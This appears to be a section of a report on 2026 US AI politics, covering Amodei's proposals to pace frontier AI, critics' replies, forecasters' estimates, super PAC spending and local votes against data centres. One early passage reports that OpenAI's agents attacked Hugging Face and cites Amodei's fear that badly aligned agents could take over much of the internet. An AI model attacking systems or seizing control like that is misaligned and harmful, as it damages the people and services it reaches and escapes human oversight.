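### Amodei's call to slow down

The next push came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who asked the American government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI if necessary. The request had 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

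In September Amodei wrote that companies had to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

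Amodei wanted "pacing", not a halt, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, and Musk also agreed with the call. The second step could break antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver.

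Trump rejected chief executives' call for an AI slowdown and blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. *Hey Dario* (2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, says Amodei must be the most annoying chief executive in the country.

David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also rejected any system in which the government approves models, arguing that companies already have to worry about product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products.

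The critics' objections were surprisingly similar. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since people who work beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for jobs there.

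Sacks and Karpf both question whether METR, the testing group Amodei suggested, is independent enough, and both want companies held responsible for the harm their products cause. But Karpf wants regulators with real power, while Sacks doesn't want anyone in Washington approving models. An accelerationist and a critic of scaling could therefore help defeat the same bill without agreeing on an alternative.

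Amodei and Sacks both welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. In the one-page document, the companies promise to police themselves with "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Sacks could agree on the text because it was vague and voluntary, and they would have had more trouble agreeing on what should happen to a company that broke its promise.

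### "Part 2" and the forecasters

In November, Amodei asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted a law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to slow frontier development in general and set a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one.

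He also disagreed with Sacks about liability. He wrote that companies should remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules, but that the threat of lawsuits was not enough on its own.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model on its own by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

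The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes the risk of extinction very seriously, estimated how much difference this would make. The figures, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
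| 60 to 90 days, required by law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These estimates are generous because they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. The six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most progress continues during the six weeks because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on better methods.

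The forecasters called the essay a step in the right direction but want to go much further. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China insisted on racing. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but they think making the risk very small would take many years. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so they think a slowdown in America alone would not be enough.

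The few months that Amodei's plan might gain at the critical moment could be very valuable if he is right about how long alignment will take, but would be far too little if the forecasters are right. Nobody has solved alignment, so neither side has a past example to show how long it takes.

None of Amodei's five principles concerns electricity, wages or who owns the technology. Critics of scaling could support his position on liability and state law without getting what they mainly want. The agreement between the chief executives had lasted almost three months by early December, but any of them could still leave it at any time.

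### Rival political funds

The camps also opposed each other in the 2026 American elections, mostly through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, got much of its money from Marc Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its rival, Public First, supports AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's network, so the contest was partly between AI companies.

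Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of the two networks' spending. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on a single candidate. He was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores lost in June, as Leading the Future had wanted, but he said the spending had made AI a bigger issue.

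The industry's funds then became more cautious. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left.

In November, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the super PACs' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency funds spent $250 million between them. Their candidates won safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

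Because Republicans did badly in general, that doesn't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, only that the money could not protect them in a bad year.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

Critics of scaling had no fund of comparable size, but they won the clearest victory of the election. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Data centres lost all but one of these votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and a Bloomberg report cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

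Voters of both parties opposed the data centres, mainly because of their local effects. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), published by the conservative-leaning Fox Business, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), published by Capital B, a news site for Black readers, emphasises utility bills and pollution and credits Black environmental organisers who had worked on the issue for years. Neither article gives fear of extinction as a main reason.

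Data centres were also an issue in larger races. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor, had called for a moratorium until the state legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end the sales tax exemption for data centres, which may cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

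A score of 40 to 1 is impressive, but it doesn't measure national opinion, because towns vote on data centres mostly where somebody has already proposed one or organised against it. Places that would welcome the tax revenue may never hold a vote. The alliance is also very new, and a developer that offered to pay for its own power lines and fund the local school might win over the voters who were worried about money.

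### Would limits on data centres serve both sides?

People who fear extinction or higher bills could both vote for a moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, who called in December 2025 for a national halt to their construction, has spoken about jobs, the power of billionaires and the danger of losing control of AI. How well a limit serves each group depends on what it covers.

| Measure | Does it slow frontier AI? | Does it help the neighbours? |
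|---|---|---|
| A ban in one town | Hardly, because the company can build elsewhere | Yes, in that town |
| A national freeze on new data centres | Somewhat | Yes, near planned sites but not existing ones |
| Clean power, with the company paying for the grid | Hardly | Yes |
| A limit on the computing power used for training | Yes, if inspectors can check it | Hardly, because the machines can do other work |

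A national freeze on new data centres comes closest to giving both camps what they want, but it would slow AI less than it seems. If a company uses 30 percent of its computing power to train models and 70 percent to serve customers, it could still double the computing power it uses for training by cutting the customers' share to 40 percent.

Efficiency would also keep improving. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's capacity for running agents recently grew about 1.8-fold in a year, apart from growth due to added raw computing power. If that continued, the number of agents at work could still grow by about 80 percent a year during a freeze, and by more if companies put better chips in their existing buildings. A freeze only in America might also move construction abroad, which would help people living near American sites but might worry doomers even more.

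The aims conflict most clearly over inspection. Inspectors could most easily check compliance with an international agreement to limit training if nearly all advanced chips were in a few enormous data centres, but those are the sites people least want to live beside. Many small data centres would spread out the noise and the demand for power, but a company or government could more easily hide a forbidden training run among them.

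A solar-powered data centre that paid its own costs and used hardly any water would satisfy many of the people who voted in November. Somebody who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would object to it as strongly as to one that ran on gas. A dirty data centre that ran only old, harmless models would not trouble a doomer much, but its neighbours would still have to breathe the exhaust. A temporary moratorium can postpone this disagreement, but the two groups would have to face it when they wrote the conditions for ending the moratorium.

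### What the public worries about

In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be concerned. Accelerationists have had a great deal of influence in Washington, but few Americans share their enthusiasm.

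In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 percent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 61 percent worried about how much energy it uses, so at least 32 percent had both worries. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The two polls used different questions and samples, but they suggest that many Americans worry about extinction and even more worry about jobs.

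The public doesn't seem to divide as the camps do, with fear of extinction on one side and worries about jobs and electricity on the other. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction didn't reliably make people less concerned about immediate harm, and the "Extreme Alarm" group in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* was worried about AI in general. Ordinary people have no research field or reputation to defend, so they can easily hold both concerns.

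Americans also tend to support caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its superintelligence statement, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for that policy, so its poll deserves some suspicion, but the result is consistent with Gallup's.

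People give up nothing by answering questions like these, and neither question mentioned a trade-off, such as a medicine arriving five years later or the loss of a new school that a local data centre would have paid for. Voters on 3 November made a real choice, but it was about buildings in their own area. Many of them could oppose a data centre in their town and still use a chatbot that runs in one elsewhere.
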